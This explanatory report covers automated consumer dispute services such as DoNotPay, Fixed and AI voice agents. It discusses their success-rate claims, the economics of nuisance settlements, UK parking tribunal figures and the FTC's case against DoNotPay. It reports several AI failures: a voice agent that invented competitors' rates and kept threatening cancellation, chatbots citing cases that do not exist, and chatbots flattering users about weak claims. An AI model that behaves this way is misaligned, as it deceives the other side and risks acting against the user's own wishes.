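# Consumer advocacy bots and automated dispute services: their record on effectiveness, accuracy and abuse

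## How automated dispute services work and how to judge them

An automated dispute service is software that prepares, sends or argues a consumer's claim against a company or public body, with little or no human work per case. The claims are mostly small, such as a parking ticket, a rising internet bill, a hard-to-cancel subscription or an insurer's refusal to pay for a scan. Companies have sold or given away such software since about 2015. Since 2023 people have also used general chatbots such as ChatGPT this way, and in 2026 AI agents reached the mass market. An agent is a language model that acts for a user, for example by phoning a company or filling in its forms.

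Vendors often describe their results by the share of disputes won. This figure is hard to interpret because some customers would have won with a letter they wrote themselves, and some companies pay because it costs less than reviewing the complaint.

### Three generations of tools

The earliest tools were questionnaires in a chat window. The best known is DoNotPay, which the student Joshua Browder built to contest parking tickets. In 2016, according to The Register's *Chatbot lawyer shreds $2.5m in parking tickets*, it asked motorists a series of quick questions and generated an appeal if they met the criteria for challenging a ticket. Software of this kind matches the answers to a predefined ground for challenge and inserts the details into a template, which is enough where the procedure is rigid, as it is for parking appeals.

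Templates don't work for negotiating a bill, because someone has to respond to what the company's staff say. Hybrid services therefore use software to take the customer's request and people to negotiate. Rocket Money is a US budgeting app that works this way. Its guide *How to submit a bill negotiation* explains that the customer picks a provider from a list and supplies log-in details or a photograph of the bill. The firm's own negotiators then contact the provider.

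Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text from a prompt and so need no template. A chatbot can draft a complaint about anything, and an agent can also send it. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on agents in markets, defines an agent as a system that autonomously perceives, reasons and acts online towards a goal its user has given it. Commercial agents are less autonomous. Wajo, whose agent Fo handles returns and refunds, keeps human assistants on call for institutions that have no website or block agents, according to CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*. Its founder, Shivani Poddar, described the systems as "still very hybrid".

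### One dispute, step by step

An automated dispute begins with intake, when the tool collects the facts. Any fact it does not ask for is missing from every later step. In an extreme example, the US Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, alleges that one DoNotPay feature asked an assault victim only for a short phrase about the incident and answered any further question with the same irrelevant stock reply. The feature then allegedly generated a half-page letter that demanded money and warned that failure to settle could end in a costly judgment.

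Next the tool picks a ground, which is the rule or contract term under which the company owes the money. A template tool can pick only from its list, so it typically errs by missing the ground that fits, either because its developers never coded it or because the law has changed since they wrote the list. A language model can instead invent a statute or company policy, an error known as hallucination, and the invented rule reads as smoothly as a real one.

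The service then sends a letter or makes a call. In Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025), a reporter cloned her voice and had an agent call to negotiate a lower price for her internet. The agent made up lower rates at competing companies and repeatedly threatened to cancel. The representative said the company didn't match competitors' prices and had no better offer. When the agent asked to be transferred to someone who could help, the reporter ended the call because she feared the agent might actually cancel a connection she needed.

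A letter generator has usually finished its work by the time the company replies, so the customer must handle a counter-argument or partial offer alone. An agent can continue the dispute. Pine, which sells one, describes using three-way calls when a company wants to confirm the customer's identity, then checking that the change appears on the next bill. Without that check, a promised credit that never arrives would be counted as a success. Agents also introduce a new risk, which is that they may accept something the user would have refused.

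If the company still says no, the customer can escalate to a regulator, an ombudsman (an independent body that decides complaints, usually free of charge), an arbitrator or a court. Errors made earlier become more serious at this stage. A wrong date that was only a nuisance in a chat window may cause the claim to fail if it is repeated on a court form, and an invented precedent may bring a penalty.

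### Why small wrongs go unchallenged

Most people with a legal grievance do nothing about it. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, cites a study estimating that about 120 million legal problems go unresolved in the United States each year, though he warns that such estimates are notoriously unreliable. Cost is the main reason. By his figures, American lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, which is more than many consumer disputes are worth. Some people never even consider the cost, because they see what happened to them as bad luck rather than a wrong for which somebody is liable.

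Companies can make complaining harder. *Taking on the Annoyance Economy*, from the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, estimates that everyday hassles, from hold music to surprise fees, cost American families at least $165 billion a year. According to *ICYMI*, the group's press note on the same work, tactics such as obstructing cancellations can raise profits by up to 200%, so a company that benefits from them has little reason to make complaining easy.

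A simple model shows what happens when software removes the cost of filing a claim. Let V be the sum in dispute, p the claimant's chance of winning, c the claimant's cost of filing (including time and irritation, valued in money) and r the company's cost of answering. The claim is worth pV on its merits, so a claimant who expects a decision on the merits files only if pV is greater than c. A company that fights spends r and also expects to lose pV, so it will settle for anything up to r + pV.

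In an illustrative case, a customer disputes a $60 charge with a one-in-ten chance of winning, so her claim is worth $6. If filing takes an evening of forms and phone calls that costs her the equivalent of $40, the claim isn't worth filing. It becomes worth filing if software cuts that cost to $1. If a proper answer costs the company $30, it would pay up to $36 to settle. Of that, $6 reflects the merits of the claim and $30 is nuisance value, the part of a settlement that a company pays only to avoid the cost of answering.

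Long before automated dispute services existed, *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) described how a claim too weak to take to trial can still produce a settlement. In its example, a plaintiff has a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Filing costs him $25 and a trial would cost another $100, so he would never go to trial for an expected $10. The defendant knows this but will still settle for any amount below $200, because defending herself until he withdraws would cost $200 and ignoring the suit would lose her $1,000 by default.

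Their analysis also corrects the $36 figure. The company would pay that much only to a customer who would continue after a refusal. If continuing would cost her more than the $6 she can expect to win, the company knows she will give up once it has answered, and the most it would pay falls to $30. Cheap software therefore helps the customer in a second way, because a $1 follow-up letter makes her threat to continue believable.

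Good claims come back to life too. Compare the $60 charge with a wrongful $30 fee that the customer would recover nine times in ten, assuming that both customers would press on and that answering costs $30 in each case:

| | Weak claim: $60, 10% chance | Strong claim: $30, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the merits | $6 | $27 |
| Worth filing at a cost of $40? | No | No |
| Worth filing at a cost of $1? | Yes | Yes |
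| Most the company would pay | $36 | $30 |
| Part of that above the merits | $30 | $3 |

The company never pays more than the sum demanded, so the strong claim can recover at most $30. The weak claim can therefore bring in more money, and a tool that counts only dollars recovered would wrongly rank it higher.

All this depends on the company losing something if it stays silent or curtly refuses, which is not the case in many consumer disputes. The internet provider in Business Insider's call could say no in five minutes and lose nothing. A complaint has nuisance value only where a rule requires the respondent to answer, or to pay a fee, before anyone has looked at the merits.

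Respondents also have defences. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the British rule, under which the loser pays both sides' costs, eliminates nuisance suits because a successful defence costs nothing. A company that faces many similar claims can also spread the cost of shared work across them. In one of their examples, defending 1,000 suits takes $20,000 of shared preparation and $50 of individual work per suit, or $70 a case, which deters any plaintiff whose own costs exceed $70. That defence looks weak against a claimant who can file for a dollar. A reputation for never settling deters people who would give up after a refusal, but not people who can continue at almost no cost.

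The company can also automate its answers and bring r down. It is doubtful that automation on both sides makes disputes cheaper overall. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that the result of adversarial proceedings depends on relative quality, so two sides with better tools may do more work to reach the same outcome.

Some evidence from US federal courts suggests that easier drafting brings more filings, though filing there is harder than asking a company for a refund. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in fiscal year 2025, against a long-run average of about 11%. The rise was concentrated in types of case that call for a well-structured story, including consumer credit disputes, and was absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy do not claim to have identified a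 causal effect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they neglect other drivers, such as the economy, and that software for detecting AI-written text is a suspect method. Easier drafting would still be expected to produce this pattern across case types, and a weak economy does not obviously explain it.

### Kinds of pressure

Leverage is whatever makes the other side prefer settling to refusing. It can come from the cost of answering a complaint, from a well-founded claim that the company owes money and would lose, or from a customer's real intention to leave or sue. It can also come from a bluff, such as threatening to leave with no plan to do so, or from a false statement by the customer or her software, such as citing a rival's offer that does not exist. Business Insider's agent combined a bluff with false statements and got nothing.

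*PieArena* (2026), a test of language models in simulated negotiations, defines lying a little differently. Its definition covers invented facts or people, misstated rules, and false claims about one's own position, including bluffs about one's alternatives.

The law is often more tolerant of bluffing. A claimant who honestly believes in the claim can ordinarily demand money and threaten to sue or switch to a competitor. The demand can become extortion or blackmail if the claimant threatens violence or something unrelated to the debt, such as exposing a manager's private life. Threatening to report a crime unless the company pays is risky, and the rules vary from place to place. Fraud generally requires a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly, to obtain money from the other side. A made-up rate attributed to a competitor is a false statement of fact, but if a voice agent invents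 it on a call the user never hears, it is much less clear that anyone made the statement knowingly.

Filing disputes in large numbers is mostly lawful. When Rosenberg and Shavell wrote, US federal courts could punish baseless pleadings but were reluctant to, because a plaintiff can almost always find an arguable basis for a suit.

### Five tests

A success rate means little without the base rate, the share of comparable disputes that succeed without the tool. Browder told The Register that 160,000 of DoNotPay's 250,000 appeals, or 64%, had succeeded. Wei, writing for Pine, puts its success rate in lowering bills at 93%. That rate would be impressive if half of the customers who call and ask for a discount get one, but if nine in ten do, the agent is mainly saving them a phone call.

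A service can achieve a high success rate just by choosing which cases to accept. Suppose half of all parking tickets are weak and are overturned on appeal 80% of the time, while the other half are sound and are overturned 20% of the time. If every ticket were appealed, 50% would be overturned. A tool that accepts only the weak tickets will report an 80% success rate even if it doesn't improve any appeal. DoNotPay was selective too, generating appeals only for people who met the criteria.

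The bias can also make a tool look worse than it is. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, found that courts dismissed complaints with signs of AI drafting more often than others, and that these complaints won no more often. One explanation it offers is that people give less weight to merit when deciding whether to file once drafting is easy. Another is that chatbots tend to agree with their users and may make a weak case feel justified. Either explanation would mean that people filed weaker claims, not that chatbots made good claims worse. A trial that gave the tool to some claimants at random would distinguish these two effects.

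Fees reduce what the consumer saves. Rocket Money charges 35% to 60% of the first year's savings, according to its *Bill Negotiation charge explained*. If it cuts a bill by $15 a month, or $180 over the year, the fee is between $63 and $108, and the company says most discounts last 12 months. From November 2, 2026, it will offer negotiation only to members of its Premium+ plan and won't charge a success fee, so the cost to compare with the savings will be the subscription. These services can also take time to use. Business Insider's reporter spent about an hour preparing a five-minute call.

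Accuracy has to be measured separately from success, because false claims sometimes win and true ones often lose. PieArena compares each statement in a transcript with the facts supplied to the two sides. This is possible in a simulation, but in a real dispute an outsider seldom has both the customer's file and the company's records, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from regulators, courts and reporters who listened in.

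Finally, someone has to pay to answer each claim. Shavell (1981), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, pointed out that a plaintiff weighs his own legal expenses but ignores the defendant's, which tends to produce too much litigation, other things equal. A claim may also have a benefit that the claimant ignores, such as stopping a company from overcharging the next customer, and this can offset the tendency. When the respondent is a public body, taxpayers bear the cost and everyone else in the queue waits longer. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) adopts the term "congested bureaucracy" for what happens when AI removes the friction that kept numbers down.

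Arbel expects the burden to fall on future claimants. Courts under pressure have often adjusted what he calls legal thermostats by demanding more evidence, tightening procedure or declaring more losses too small to matter. The rules might then bar a person with a good $30 claim from filing it, even though software has made filing nearly free.

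## Parking ticket appeals

Parking tickets suit automation because there are few grounds for cancelling one and the procedure hardly varies. Tribunals in England and Wales also publish how many appeals motorists win, which makes it easier to check a service's claims about itself.

### How DoNotPay worked

According to The Register, Joshua Browder set up DoNotPay after collecting at least 30 parking tickets in London. Chiel writes in *This robot lawyer has beaten over 160,000 parking tickets* that Browder learned the rules to avoid paying, contested tickets for friends and family, and then built the website as a school project. Quartz's *An AI-powered chatbot has overturned 160,000 parking tickets* reports that the programming took him three months and that traffic lawyers helped him list the most common reasons for dismissing a ticket, free of charge.

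The tool was built around a list of grounds for appeal. It asked where the motorist had received the ticket, then asked questions such as whether a parking sign was easy to see, until it found a ground for the appeal. Sometimes it showed a menu of grounds instead. In the UK it could also file the appeal electronically. When it launched in New York at the end of March 2016, it could only fill in the form, which motorists had to send themselves.

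In the Fortune article *You Can Now Appeal Parking Tickets Via Bot in New York City*, Eha (2016) described the chat as powered by machine learning. Chiel called it "basically a series of menus", which fits the other accounts better.

### The 64% claim

Eha reported on April 1, 2016 that DoNotPay had generated about 101,000 appeals in the UK and that 44% had succeeded. By late June, Browder was claiming 64%. The difference between the two sets of figures shows what must have happened in the three months between them:

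| | April 2016 | June 2016 | Added in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 101,000 | 250,000 | 149,000 |
| Wins | 44,440 | 160,000 | 115,560 |
| Success rate | 44% | 64% | 78% |
| Savings | $3.8 million | $4 million | $0.2 million |
| Savings per win | $86 | $25 | $2 |

The later appeals would have had to succeed 78% of the time, or less if some of the new wins came from appeals that were still pending in April. But DoNotPay was growing fast, so a larger share of its appeals should have been pending in June than in April, which would have held down the overall success rate.

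Between April and June, reported wins rose 3.6-fold, but reported savings rose by only about 5%, from $3.8 million to $4 million. For the April figure, Eha cautiously assumed that users would otherwise have paid early at half price; at full price, the savings were $7.6 million. Even at the half-price value per win, 160,000 wins would have saved nearly $14 million. Press reports of the June total also differed. The Register gave $2.5 million, Chiel assumed $60 a ticket and got about $10 million, and Mental Floss' *A Robot Lawyer Helped People Get Out of 160,000 Parking Tickets* treated the $4 million as the value of all 250,000 tickets, won or lost. Perhaps someone updated the number of wins and left the April savings roughly unchanged, in which case nobody calculated the June savings from the cases themselves.

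The New York figures make the totals harder to reconcile. Quartz attributed 9,000 cases to the city, apparently meaning wins. Chiel, citing Browder's interview with the New York Post, gives 10,000 wins out of 24,000 contested tickets. Those two counts imply success rates of 38% and 42%, well below 64%. All of the New York appeals came after the April count, so if the 250,000 includes them, about 84% of the UK appeals added since April would have had to succeed. It is also unclear how Browder knew the New York results, since motorists there had to send the appeals themselves and some may not have.

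The launch date is uncertain. Eha put it in September 2015, but a June 2016 Quartz article put it 21 months before publication, around September 2014.

All of these success rates came from Browder. The 2016 articles cite no council, court or tribunal records to support them, and Chiel wondered in print whether the numbers were real. In 2025, after the US Federal Trade Commission had brought its case over DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" claims, IBTimes UK's *Drivers Using AI to Beat Parking Fines Exposed* still described independent verification of the parking figures as limited. The 44% figure is more plausible than the 64% figure but no better sourced.

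### What motorists win without a tool

Even if the 64% figure was accurate, it might not have been impressive. Mental Floss reported, without naming a source, that motorists overturn up to 60% of the UK tickets they contest and have up to a 50-50 chance in some American cities. By that standard, DoNotPay did worse than average in April and slightly better in June.

Recent official success rates are lower. London's parking tribunal decided 21,246 parking appeals in 2024–25 and allowed 10,496 of them, or 49%, according to the Environment and Traffic Adjudicators' *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025). The year before, it allowed 55%. For the rest of England and Wales, the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) reports that 3,519 of 9,787 parking appeals succeeded, or 36%.

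These figures aren't directly comparable with DoNotPay's, because a motorist reaches a tribunal only after the council has rejected a written challenge, whereas most of DoNotPay's letters must have been first challenges to a council. The London tribunal decided fewer than a tenth as many parking appeals in 2024–25 as Browder claimed for his tool. Councils also have discretion to cancel a ticket, while tribunal adjudicators must refuse an appeal that has no legal ground, however sympathetic the motorist's case.

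Very few people take a penalty to a tribunal. The Independent's *Experts slam ‘money-making exercise’ as London motorists hit by 10 million fines* reports 9,462,185 penalties in London for the year in which the tribunal registered 48,484 appeals of all kinds, or one for every 195 penalties.

A driver with a £130 penalty can usually settle it for £65 by paying within 14 days. If she gives up the discount to appeal, and her chance of winning is p, she can expect to pay £130 × (1 − p), which is less than £65 only if p is above one half. A free appeal letter saves her an evening's work, but she still risks paying an extra £65 unless the council agrees to extend the discount.

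The discount therefore deters good appeals as well as weak ones. The AA, a British motoring organisation, guessed in The Independent's *‘Thousands of drivers paying invalid traffic fines every year’* that for each successful appeal, perhaps hundreds more drivers pay invalid fines at half price. The AA was referring to bus-lane and moving-traffic penalties, but drivers face the same temptation with parking penalties.

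The mix of tickets DoNotPay handled could have raised or lowered its success rate. The tool turned away tickets with no known ground for appeal, which should have raised the rate. But it also attracted motorists who would otherwise have paid, and some of them probably had weak cases, which would have lowered it.

Motorists can win an appeal without persuading the tribunal, because councils don't contest every case. At both parking tribunals, councils had not contested about 59% of the appeals that motorists won. When councils did contest an appeal, motorists won 29% of the time in London and 22% elsewhere.

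Some appeals might succeed uncontested because preparing a proper answer may cost the council more in staff time than the penalty it loses by sending no evidence. Appealing is free, and a losing motorist pays the council's costs only if she has behaved frivolously, vexatiously or wholly unreasonably. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal received no costs applications from councils in 2025–26, and London's adjudicators awarded councils costs in only 74 cases in 2024–25.

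But councils also concede because the motorist turns out to be right. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal explains that people often don't produce their best evidence, such as medical records or proof that they had sold the car, until they appeal. London's adjudicators complain that councils often give no reason for conceding. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of concession, so they can't show how many uncontested appeals deserved to win.

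### Fixed and the cities

The app Fixed started in San Francisco in 2013. *Fixed App Contests Parking Tickets For You* (Van Allen, 2014) describes how the user photographed a ticket and the app estimated the chance of success. The company then looked for errors on the ticket, checked the street signs on Google Street View and sent the city a letter. It charged a quarter of the fine if it won and nothing if it lost.

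According to San Francisco records reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Fixed app falls short in contesting parking tickets* (2014), Fixed got 20% of its tickets dismissed at administrative review in the first months of 2014, compared with 28% for members of the public who contested their own. Boing Boing's *Fixed* (2014) quotes a similar public rate from the city's transportation agency, which said motorists contested 5% of tickets and overturned 30% of those.

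David Hegarty, the founder, accused the agency of possibly "willfully discriminating against our contests" and complained that it gave no reasons for its refusals. The agency denied this and said it dismisses any ticket when there is a valid reason to do so.

Selection may explain the gap better than discrimination. A person who contests a ticket alone must think it worth the trouble, while a Fixed customer risked nothing and could send in every ticket. The grounds for appeal may also have differed. Hegarty said that most tickets contain an error that should cancel them but that cities are lenient with themselves, according to LAist's *You Can't Use The App That Fights Parking Tickets In L.A. Anymore*. If his staff relied on small errors that reviewers usually forgave, a motorist with a photograph of a missing sign would do better. The 20% figure doesn't prove that the app made anyone's case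 worse, but it doesn't support the idea that expert letters improve the odds.

Fixed's fee widened the gap for customers. On a $60 ticket, a 20% chance of keeping $45 after the fee is worth $9, while a 28% chance of keeping $60 without the app is worth $16.80. If those odds applied to the same ticket, Fixed was worth using only for someone who valued the saved effort at more than $7.80. Many people would, so there is a reasonable case for the app, though a more modest one than its publicity suggested.

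In October 2015, Fixed stopped taking parking tickets in San Francisco, Oakland and Los Angeles, according to Route Fifty's *Cities kick out smartphone app that fights parking tickets* (2015). All three cities used Xerox to run much of their ticketing. Hegarty said Xerox had been blocking the app from the ticketing websites, and he suspected San Francisco had asked it to. The city's agency denied making the request. It said Xerox had stopped mass electronic submissions for all its clients for security reasons, and that Fixed could still submit protests online or on paper.

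Whoever was responsible for it, the block restored the work of filing that the software had removed, without anyone having to rule on whether Fixed's appeals were any good. Fixed could get around the block, but doing so took too much of its employees' time.

A rival, Cited, charged 20% of the fine, and a spokesman told LAist that its success rate was in the 80% range. In Los Angeles, its home city, fewer than 34% of drivers who fought a ticket in 2012 had it cancelled, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Is LA's System to Fight Parking Tickets Rigged?*. Cited's higher rate could reflect well-written appeals or a selection of tickets that were easier to contest, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing how many tickets it turned away.

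### AI-written appeals

Chatbots such as ChatGPT have no list of grounds to pick from, and as a result, London's Environment and Traffic Adjudicators report, invented cases are appearing in appeals. The adjudicators still accept AI as a legitimate research tool. One appellant cited seven cases, of which five did not exist and two were irrelevant to his point. Even genuine citations often achieve little, because one adjudicator's decision doesn't bind another. According to IBTimes UK, the chief adjudicator, Anthony Chan, described a man who threatened to take him to the High Court based on a case Chan didn't recognise, and who never replied when Chan asked for a copy.

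The adjudicators' account doesn't specify the type of penalty in the seven-case appeal or how many appeals were written by AI. IBTimes UK presents this as a story about parking fines, but the tribunal decides nearly as many moving-traffic cases as parking cases.

The most detailed complaint about AI from a London tribunal is in the Road User Charging Adjudicators' *Annual report 2025-26*. The report covers penalties under the Congestion Charge, the emission zones and the Silvertown and Blackwall tunnel charges, but not parking. The chief adjudicator, Alison Spicer, describes long, legalistic submissions full of irrelevant case law, out of proportion to the issues and the penalty.

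If chatbots were bringing in weaker appeals, motorists should be winning a smaller share of the cases that the authorities choose to fight. The tribunals' figures allow a rough test. Here withdrawn appeals count as lost:

| Tribunal and years | Appeals received | Share won when contested |
|---|---|---|
| London parking, 2023–24 to 2024–25 | 21,881 to 24,899 | 37% to 29% |
| Parking in the rest of England and Wales, 2024–25 to 2025–26 | 9,724 to 11,156 | 26% to 22% |
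| London road charges, 2024–25 to 2025–26 | 18,492 to 22,420 | 12% to 12% |

Figures from both parking tribunals fit the suspicion that AI has weakened appeals. Appeals rose by around 14% or 15%, and motorists won a smaller share of the cases that councils contested. London's councils conceded 29% of parking appeals in both years, so the drop there is unlikely to come from councils conceding more of the strong cases. The road-charge tribunal's figures fit less well. Its adjudicators complain most about AI, yet appeals rose by a fifth while the success rate stayed flat, having fallen from 21% the year before. None of the three tribunals counts AI-written appeals, so something else may have weakened the cases. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal does not mention AI in its account of the year's workload.

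Spicer responded to the long submissions by limiting written representations to three A4 pages in 12-point Arial. Under the London Tribunals practice direction, any skeleton argument counts towards the three pages, and the stated aim is to keep the procedure proportionate to the penalty. This is a mild case of the tightening that Arbel predicted. The limit doesn't hurt most motorists, since a typical appeal depends on whether they paid or who owned the car, but it also applies to the rare person with a complicated case.

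With the limit in place, the adjudicators' average time per postal decision has hardly grown, from 12.2 minutes in 2024–25 to 12.6 in 2025–26. The strain has instead increased the backlog, with the number of postal appeals awaiting a decision at the end of the year rising from 739 to 1,981. Neither figure includes the time that Transport for London's staff spend preparing answers, and long submissions may add the most work there.

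There is less evidence from councils. Alessandro Georgiou, the leader of Enfield council in north London, has said that more residents are using AI to challenge decisions and that parking appeals have risen markedly, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report on the growth of AI-written complaints. The summary includes no figures from him, and it is unclear whether he meant first challenges to the council or appeals to the tribunal.

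UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, another summary of the Guardian's article, cites Transport for London committee minutes on a noticeable increase in appeals that looked AI-generated and made technical but often inaccurate claims. Both summaries place this remark next to figures on freedom-of-information requests, and neither identifies the kind of appeal. Transport for London's *Minutes of the Audit and Assurance Committee* (2025), which record the September 2025 meeting, cover information requests but do not contain the remark, so it must come from another meeting. The appeals could be against road-charge penalties or refusals to release information, so they are not good evidence about parking.

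Chatbots may matter more in disputes with private car parks. A private operator has to sue a driver who refuses to pay, so the company must decide whether a small claim is worth a hearing. SlashGear's *Free Legal Advice From ChatGPT Actually Helped A Man Win* describes the case of Rafal Goral, a refinery worker from Essex whom Smart Parking charged £100 in 2023 because his payment came 16 minutes after he arrived. ChatGPT drafted his replies to the company and its debt collectors, and later his court defence. By then the demand had grown to about £300. He turned down an offer to settle for £60, and in September 2026, weeks before the hearing, he learned that the case was over and he owed nothing.

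Goral blamed the delay on a queue at a cash-only machine and a slow app download. Smart Parking disputes this, saying the payment machines were working that day, and has not explained why it gave up. It may have judged his defence to be sound, or it may have realised that he could use a free chatbot to keep answering its letters and that a hearing would cost too much over £300.

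## The US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay

DoNotPay soon expanded from parking tickets to selling help with contracts, divorces and lawsuits. On September 25, 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of promoting this wider service as a "robot lawyer" without checking that it worked like a lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and change its advertising. The case was one of five that the FTC (2024) announced together as Operation AI Comply.

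The FTC's documents describe how DoNotPay collected facts, what its software could draw on, and how little of that software anyone had tested. They contain no figures on how many customers won.

### From parking appeals to a robot lawyer

According to the FTC, DoNotPay had offered a general membership since 2019. The price varied, but it was $36 every two months during the period relevant to the case. From 2021 the company also offered a small-business plan at $49.99 a month. Members got help with chores such as claiming rebates, applying for college fee waivers and making passport photos. The legal features covered more serious matters, including divorce settlements, restraining orders, living trusts and suits in small claims court.

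DoNotPay had about 250,000 subscribers by June 2021, according to a rival's lawsuit, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois summarised in *MillerKing LLC v. DoNotPay Inc* (2023).

A subscription was an expensive way to contest one small charge. A motorist who joined to fight a single $60 ticket paid $36 whether she won or lost, so she needed a 60% chance of winning to do as well, on average, as paying the ticket. Fixed would have charged her $15, and only if she won. The membership made more sense for people with several disputes, but it renewed automatically, so anyone who forgot to cancel kept paying.

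DoNotPay called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and told website visitors that they could sue anyone at the press of a button. It warned them against unreliable letter templates and promised an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to their case. If the letter failed, the company offered to prepare the forms for small claims court and write a script for the hearing. It also advertised a way to sue for assault without a lawyer. On that page, it advised that handling such a case alone might not be the best approach and said a "professional team" was available to answer questions.

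The website also displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that compared the robot lawyer favourably with human ones. A high-school student had written it in an opinion piece for High School Insider, a site where the newspaper lets young people publish their work.

### What the FTC alleged

A lawyer handling a breach of contract needs to know what the contract required, when the other side broke it and what the breach cost. The FTC alleges that DoNotPay's legal features asked users for very little information. The agency's main example is the assault feature, which answered any further details with stock instructions for editing the user's profile in the settings menu.

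Some subscribers complained that the service hadn't asked for facts relevant to their contract claims, had overlooked important legal issues and had produced documents they couldn't use. The FTC doesn't give the number of complaints, so it is impossible to tell how common these failures were.

DoNotPay built the service from a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the FTC, nobody had trained any of these on a comprehensive and current body of US law, or on applying the law to particular facts. This is less damning than it sounds, because software can fill in a parking appeal template without training on case law, and a good lawyer could write one demand letter for thousands of customers to adapt.

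The FTC alleges that DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice from most of the legal features, and that the company had not employed or retained lawyers to do so. This alleged lack of testing is harder to excuse because customers who needed the service probably could not judge whether a letter was sound, so only the company could catch mistakes before the letter went out.

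DoNotPay also advertised a feature that would check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the owner's email address. The company said the problems the feature found could otherwise cost $125,000 in legal fees. The FTC says the feature did no such analysis. The agency also says members couldn't use some features advertised as part of the general membership, including copyright protection, defamation letters, non-compete agreements and residential leases.

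### The charges, and the missing success rate

The FTC brought two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The first was that DoNotPay had claimed its technology worked like a human lawyer when this was false, misleading or unsupported by evidence. The FTC could prove this charge by showing that the company lacked evidence for the claim when it made it, without proving that any letter was defective. The second charge was simply that DoNotPay's claims about the website checker and the missing membership features were false or misleading.

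Neither charge required the FTC to find out how often customers won their disputes, and it didn't try to. It did not examine Browder's claimed 64% success rate for parking appeals, or compare DoNotPay's letters with letters that consumers wrote themselves. It compared the service with a human lawyer because the advertisements had done so. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $60 charge, so for most small disputes it is more useful to compare the service with writing a letter oneself or giving up.

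Commissioner Andrew Ferguson was more certain that customers had suffered. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he called the legal advice "wholly inadequate" and warned that relying on it could be ruinous. That is plausible for a divorce agreement or a claim close to its filing deadline, but the complaint identifies no customer who lost a case because of a bad document.

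A DoNotPay spokesperson said the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago", out of millions, and services the company had long since discontinued, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The $193,000 payment would refund a full year's membership, at $36 every two months, for about 890 people, or 77 cents for each of 250,000 subscribers. The amount therefore fits the company's account better than it fits a refund for everyone who saw the advertisements, but the order doesn't explain how the parties arrived at it.

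The case also doesn't show whether DoNotPay's customers won because their claims had merit or because the claims were expensive to answer. A company can safely ignore a letter, but not a small claims suit. In June 2022, Browder said on Twitter that DoNotPay had started more than 1,000 small claims suits in 42 states, apparently all against one cryptocurrency exchange. If so, answering them would have been expensive for the exchange even if every claim was weak. Browder didn't give the results in his post, and the FTC's complaint doesn't mention the suits.

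### Practising law without a licence

US states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, partly to protect people who can't judge the quality of legal advice. How this rule applies to software is often unclear. A company can sell a blank form without practising law, but if it also chooses the form, fills it in and advises the customer how to use it, its work begins to resemble a lawyer's. Calling the product a lawyer adds to the legal risk in California, which also bans unlicensed people from presenting themselves as lawyers.

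The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened an investigation into DoNotPay in November 2021. The FTC's complaint recounts what the company promised the Bar, and a private lawsuit, Edelson PC's *Faridian v. DoNotPay, Inc*, describes another promise that Browder made in public. The FTC's screenshots show what happened afterwards:

| Date | Promise | Later screenshots |
|---|---|---|
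| January 21, 2022 | Browder tells the Bar that DoNotPay will stop calling itself the world's first robot lawyer | The slogan is on the website in March 2023 |
| January 25, 2023 | Browder says on Twitter that defamation letters and divorce agreements will go "effective immediately" | A page promoting defamation letters is still up in March and May 2023 |
| June 15, 2023 | After a cease-and-desist notice from the Bar, DoNotPay says its website no longer offers legal documents or the "robot lawyer" and "sue anyone" slogans | The slogans appear on TikTok in August 2023 and in the Apple and Google app stores in November |

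DoNotPay may have kept part of the last promise. All the FTC's screenshots of pages selling contracts, demand letters and small claims filings date from before June 15, 2023, which supports the company's statement that it had dropped those services. But the FTC cites a page on Denver parking tickets, captured from the company's website in April 2024, as evidence that DoNotPay was still calling itself a robot lawyer.

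Browder's January 2023 announcement followed the collapse of his most ambitious plan, to have a chatbot argue a case in court. According to The Swaddle's *World’s First “Robot Lawyer” Will Soon Defend a Human in Court*, a defendant contesting a speeding ticket would wear an earpiece connected to a smartphone, and the software would listen to the arguments and tell the defendant what to say. Nobody else in the courtroom would know the defendant was using it. Courts often ban internet-connected devices, so DoNotPay planned to rely on rules that allow hearing aids. The company would compensate the defendant for taking part and pay any fine.

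Garattoni's *Inteligência artificial não vai mais defender um réu em julgamento nos EUA* reports that Browder also offered $1 million to any lawyer who would wear an earpiece before the US Supreme Court and repeat whatever the software suggested. The traffic hearing was set for February 22, 2023, but Browder called off the plan within about three weeks of announcing it, blaming threats from "State Bar prosecutors". Wiener Zeitung's *Der Richter und sein Roboter* reports that a bar association had raised the possibility of six months in jail.

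Garattoni suspected the plan had been a publicity stunt all along. Whatever Browder intended, one hearing would have revealed little about the software, since the outcome of a single speeding case can depend on the facts or the judge. It would also have been a strange test of whether the tool was worth using, because the defendant had nothing to lose.

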